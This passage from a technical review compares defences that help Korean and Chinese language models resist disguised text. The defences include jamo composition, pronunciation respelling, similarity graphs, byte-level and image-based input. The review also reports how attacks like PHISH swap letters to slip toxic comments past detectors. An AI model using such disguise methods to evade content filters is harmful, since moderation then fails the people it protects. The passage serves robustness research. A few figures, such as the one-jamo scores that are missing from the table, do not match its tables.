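KOMBO needs training from scratch, whereas SCRIPT, an add-on that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2026, supplies jamo information to an existing subword model. For the token 감기, it builds vectors for 감 and 기 from their jamo in much the same way as KOMBO. A small network then processes the two vectors in order and produces one vector for the whole token, which an attention layer combines with the token's original embedding. The add-on learns while the model trains for a particular task.

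The original tokeniser stays in place. If a vowel swap turns the token 감기 into 검 and 기, the add-on can encode that 검 contains ㄱ and ㅁ, but it cannot restore 감기.

SCRIPT improved most scores on ordinary Korean tasks, with average gains of up to 1.6 points on language-understanding tests. For the 2.4-billion-parameter version of EXAONE, accuracy on KorNLI rose from 84.0 to 85.8 per cent. But when the researchers attached the add-on to a BERT model that reads single syllables, the model's average over five tasks fell from 64.5 to 63.9.

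None of these tests adds typing errors or disguises. The closest is grammar correction, where the input contains real mistakes. SCRIPT raised the F0.5 score of a 1.2-billion-parameter model from 81.2 to 81.9 on texts by native speakers, and from 38.9 to 41.7 on texts by learners. F0.5 gives more weight to making correct changes than to finding every error. In one example, a smaller model left 테니그 unchanged, but with SCRIPT it produced 테니스 ("tennis"), which differs by one jamo. These gains in repairing text are modest, and they don't show how much worse a toxicity detector with SCRIPT would perform under attack.

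Shared jamo can bring the vectors of related forms closer together, as intended. Across 50 pairs of a verb and its past tense, such as 자다 ("sleep") and 잤다 ("slept"), the average similarity of the vectors rose from 0.71 to 0.80. The same effect could bring unrelated words that differ in one jamo closer together.

### Why jamo tokens are not enough

Byte-pair encoding can also start from jamo, as it does in the translation system of Lee and colleagues. Their system translated better than syllable-based and byte-based systems when training text was scarce or the vocabulary was small. They did not measure robustness, and there is reason to expect that this method gives only limited protection.

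Once the merges join ㄱ, ㅏ and ㅁ into one token, the letters are no longer separate in the model's input. If ㄱ, ㅓ and ㅁ also become a token, 감 and 검 are again unrelated entries in the vocabulary. This happens more often as the vocabulary grows. KOMBO avoids the problem because it looks up each jamo separately and merges the vectors afterwards.

Jamo-based merging offers more ways to vary the segmentation during training, an advantage that Lee and colleagues list. The three syllables of 감기가 allow at most 2² = 4 segmentations, while its seven jamo allow 2⁶ = 64 if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. Training on such variations would expose a model to more small pieces, though the pieces would still spell the correct word.

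An older experiment by Kwon and colleagues separates the effect of reading jamo from the effect of training on mistakes. They compared three ways of turning words into vectors, then used the vectors to classify film reviews. The table shows the percentage of reviews classified correctly when 0 or 40 per cent of the words contained typing errors.

| Method | No added errors | Errors in 40% of words | Loss |
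|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 64.1 | 58.4 | 5.7 |
| Sequences of jamo | 68.8 | 62.3 | 6.5 |
| Jamo, with typing errors in training | 68.3 | 64.2 | 4.1 |

The second method was more accurate than the first throughout but lost slightly more accuracy from the errors. The third lost the least. For this method, Kwon and colleagues generated at least 10 misspellings of each word and trained a network to give them nearly the same vector as the correct spelling. The test errors followed the same rules as the training errors, so the test didn't measure how the method would handle a new kind of mistake.

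### Does it help to know how the text sounds?

To defend against the sound-based swaps in PHISH, Kim and colleagues used a program called g2pK to respell each comment as it sounds, then gave their toxicity detectors both versions. For example, 낮이 ("daytime" with a subject particle) becomes 나지.

An ordinary detector uses self-attention, in which each position in the text gathers information from the other positions. The researchers added the sounds in two ways:

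- **Sequential MESH** keeps self-attention and adds a cross-attention layer after it in every block. In the new layer, each position in the text gathers information from the respelled version.
- **Direct MESH** replaces self-attention with cross-attention, so that the detector has fewer opportunities to spread the effects of a damaged word through the text.

Both versions were trained only on unaltered comments. The table shows F1 on unaltered text and on text in which PHISH had changed two jamo per syllable in 30 per cent of the replaceable syllables.

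| Dataset | Detector | Unaltered: plain | Unaltered: direct | Unaltered: sequential | Attacked: plain | Attacked: direct | Attacked: sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-HATERS | BERT | 73.8 | 74.2 | 78.9 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| K-HATERS | RoBERTa | 65.0 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 31.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| K-HATERS | KCBERT | 76.2 | 76.6 | 80.8 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 71.6 |
| KoLD | BERT | 75.1 | 75.9 | 79.5 | 56.6 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
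| KoLD | RoBERTa | 72.6 | 75.9 | 75.9 | 41.6 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| KoLD | KCBERT | 77.5 | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.2 | 72.4 | 72.7 |

The sequential version had a higher F1 than the plain detector in every row, but on K-HATERS its lead over plain BERT shrank under attack. On unaltered text, sequential BERT scored 78.9 and plain BERT 73.8, a lead of 5.1 points. With one jamo changed per syllable at the same rate, the scores were 70.8 and 69.5, a lead of 1.3 points.

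The results on KoLD are more favourable, with the two-jamo attack widening sequential BERT's lead from 4.4 to 14.3 points. The defence therefore protects against some attacks, and it helps most where the plain detector had collapsed. Even with the defence, however, several of these detectors are not very useful. RoBERTa with MESH reaches only 67 to 70 under this attack, little more than the 66.7 from flagging every comment.

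Kim and colleagues take the gains on unaltered text as a sign that real comments already contain sound-based disguises. But the sequential version also has an extra attention layer in every block, which could improve a detector whatever information it receives. Direct MESH receives the same sounds without the extra layer, and it raised the scores of BERT and KCBERT on unaltered text by less than a point. A fairer comparison for the sequential version would be a plain detector with an additional self-attention layer.

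The respelled version does not restore the original sounds either. g2pK can make 낮 and 낯 identical when they stand alone. But if PHISH changes 방 ("room") to 빵 ("bread"), g2pK correctly produces the sounds of "bread". It also cannot turn 캄긔 back into 감기, because 캄 and 감 sound different, even though 긔 is pronounced like 기.

Part of the benefit may come from the tokeniser instead. Under the one-jamo attack on K-HATERS, 17.9 per cent of BERT's tokens for the written text were "unknown", compared with 9.8 per cent for the respelled version. On unaltered comments, the written text had fewer unknown tokens, at 0.4 per cent compared with 3.5 per cent. Respelling probably replaces some rare syllables with common ones, so the respelled version keeps words that became "unknown" tokens in the written text.

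### Lists of similar characters for Chinese

A Chinese character has no letters from which a program can work out its sound, so a defence has to look up which characters are alike. *RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) stores this information in a graph, a network that links characters that look or sound similar. It contains 7,707 characters and 109,706 links. The graph should help with disguises such as replacing 博彩 ("gambling") with 菠菜 ("spinach"), since both are *bocai* apart from the tones.

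Finding similar shapes was harder than finding similar sounds. An earlier graph, based on images of the characters, placed 微 close to 徵, which has the same left-to-right layout, but not to 薇, which is 微 with an extra component on top. That component pushes 微 down, so the two images match poorly. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared stroke order, because the shared part has the same stroke sequence wherever it appears.

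RoChBert turns each character's place in the graph into a vector and combines these vectors with BERT's output. The researchers also trained it on altered texts. An attack changes a text one word at a time, and they kept the intermediate versions as well as the final one that fooled the model, which gave them more training examples from the same number of queries.

The RoChBert paper reports that its method reduced the success rate of unlimited attacks by 59.43 per cent and of limited ones by 39.33 per cent, with an accuracy of 93.30 per cent. These figures combine the effects of the graph and the training on attacked text. The graph also contains the same similarities of shape and sound that the attacks used to choose replacement characters.

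Zhang and colleagues conclude that RoChBert does not sacrifice accuracy on ordinary text, but their results support this better for reviews and news than for OCNLI, a Chinese test of whether one sentence follows from another. On OCNLI, ordinary BERT scored 71.6 per cent, and three versions of RoChBert scored between 67.3 and 70.3. Across four base models, accuracy fell in 10 of 12 comparisons. The links RoChBert adds between characters may do little harm when a review contains many clues to its verdict, but more when the answer depends on a single word.

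Xiong and colleagues use a similar graph but add its information to the text itself. Their system, CHANGE, processes a parcel scam like this:

1. The text contains 筷递, in which 筷 ("chopstick") replaces the identically pronounced 快 of 快递 ("courier delivery").
2. A language model calculates how probable each character is in its context, and the system marks the least probable ones as suspicious.
3. It looks up characters that could have been the original, such as 快 and 块 ("piece"), and appends them to the text with a label for the type of similarity.
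4. It restricts attention so that each appended character can exchange information only with the suspicious character it might replace.

The last step keeps a wrong suggestion from affecting the rest of the sentence. Further training on 14 GB of text teaches the model to detect altered characters and predict the original character and how it was disguised. Xiong and colleagues report that the model outperforms existing models under attack on several tasks.

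Yue and colleagues found that large language models could usually identify how a character sounds but often failed to get from the sound to the intended word. CHANGE addresses this problem by giving the model candidate words, but it still depends on the second step. A replacement that fits its context well will not look improbable, and the system always marks a fixed share of the characters, even in undisguised text.

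### What a byte-level model receives

Byte-level models need no list of characters and have no "unknown" tokens. Google's ByT5 processes every byte separately. Newer designs shorten the sequence by grouping bytes inside the model. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict, and H-Net learns where to put the boundaries between groups. In the experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues, the model with ByT5's tokeniser was among the most robust, but the experiment did not include Korean.

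Korean is an awkward case because bytes do not line up with jamo. Three edits to 감, each of one jamo, show how irregular the relation is:

| Syllable | Jamo changed | Bytes | Bytes that differ from 감 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 감 | none | EA B0 90 | 0 |
| 갑 | final | EA B0 91 | 1 |
| 검 | vowel | EA B2 80 | 2 |
| 남 | initial | EB 82 A8 | 3 |

Of the 65 syllables that differ from 감 by one jamo, 29 differ in one byte, 22 in two and 14 in all three. Changing 감 to 남 changes all three bytes, even though two of the three letters stay the same. The final ㅁ is not encoded as a fixed byte either, since the last byte is 90 in 감, 80 in 검 and A8 in 남. A byte-level model could learn these patterns from enough text, but the input does not make them obvious.

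Normalisation could improve the match. NFD converts 감 and 검 into separate conjoining jamo, each with three bytes of its own:

- 감 = E1 84 80, E1 85 A1, E1 86 B7
- 검 = E1 84 80, E1 85 A5, E1 86 B7

Now only one byte in nine differs, and the unchanged letters keep their codes. However, every syllable with a final consonant takes three times as many bytes.

Devanagari and Tibetan already have this advantage. When कि becomes की, for example, the three bytes of the consonant क stay the same. Chinese benefits much less. Unicode arranges most characters by radical, so 微 (E5 BE AE) and 徵 (E5 BE B5) share two bytes, but 薇 (E8 96 87), which contains 微 and sounds the same, shares none with it.

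A byte-level model also can't use shared bytes to match a broken-up syllable block to the original, because 감 and the separate jamo ㄱㅏㅁ have no bytes in common. Its only advantage in such cases is that it keeps all the information and doesn't have to rely on a token for a whole word.

### What an image adds

A model can also read text as an image. PIXEL, a 2022 model, draws the text and cuts the image into small squares. Text that looks the same on screen therefore gives the model the same input, even if the encoding differs. This holds whether 감 is one code point or three, and whether or not an invisible character stands between two letters.

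The following table compares what stays the same under several disguises. The sound column assumes that someone reads the characters aloud on their own.

| Change | Jamo | Sound | Bytes | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 감 → 검 | 2 of 3 | Both consonants | 1 of 3 | All but the position of a short stroke |
| 낮 → 낯 | 2 of 3 | Everything | 2 of 3 | All but a small stroke |
| 멍 → 댕 | 1 of 3 | Only the final consonant | 1 of 3 | Most of the outline |
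| 감 → ㄱㅏㅁ | All 3, if the codes match | Depends on the program | None | The letters, but not their layout |
| 微 → 薇 | Not applicable | Everything | None | One component, in a new position |
| 应 → 赢 | Not applicable | Everything except the tone | None of the last two bytes | Very little |

The third row is the strongest case for reading text as images, because 멍 and 댕 have little in common except their outline. Images help least in the last row, since a picture of 赢 ("to win") doesn't show that it sounds like 应 ("should"). Homophones of this kind were the hardest disguise for language models in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

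Korean sound swaps are different because the shapes of Hangul letters reflect their sounds. ㅋ is ㄱ with one more stroke, and ㅑ is ㅏ with one more. Many of the swaps in PHISH therefore use letters that look and sound similar, so reading text as an image could help a model with sound swaps as well as visual ones. The image would have to be sharp enough to show the extra stroke, and a model that ignores such details would also confuse real words, such as 방 and 빵.

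Wang and colleagues' tests on Chinese give some indirect support for reading text as images. When models received a picture, look-alike symbols were no longer more harmful than split characters. However, these were general-purpose models that accept images, not models built to read all their text that way. A program may also miss a component that two characters share even when the picture shows it, as the earlier graph's failure to match 微 with 薇 suggests.

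### The cost of smaller units

If a good tokeniser compresses Korean text to 1.8 characters per token, a byte-level model needs up to 5.4 times as many units for the same text. If every layer worked on single bytes, the part of the computation that grows with the square of the sequence length would be up to about 29 times as large. Grouping bytes or jamo before the main layers avoids most of this extra computation. KOMBO's main layers, for example, work on one vector per syllable.

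Reported training times for KOMBO conflict. Its developers found that it trained in almost half the time of the subword model. In the later SCRIPT paper, Kim and colleagues found that KOMBO was slower than BERT when training for a specific task. With inputs of 512 tokens, a round of training took 87 seconds for BERT, 169 for BERT with SCRIPT and 308 for KOMBO.

The length limits may explain the conflict. In the first comparison, training on general text was limited to 128 units at a time. If those units were jamo, KOMBO could process at most 42 syllables at a time, while 128 subword tokens cover much more text. The later paper also reports that KOMBO needed about 50 GB of memory at the longest setting, compared with 17.6 GB for BERT and 18.7 GB with SCRIPT. It reports that all three measurements were made on a single RTX 3090, a graphics card with only 24 GB, but does not explain how KOMBO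 could have used 50 GB.
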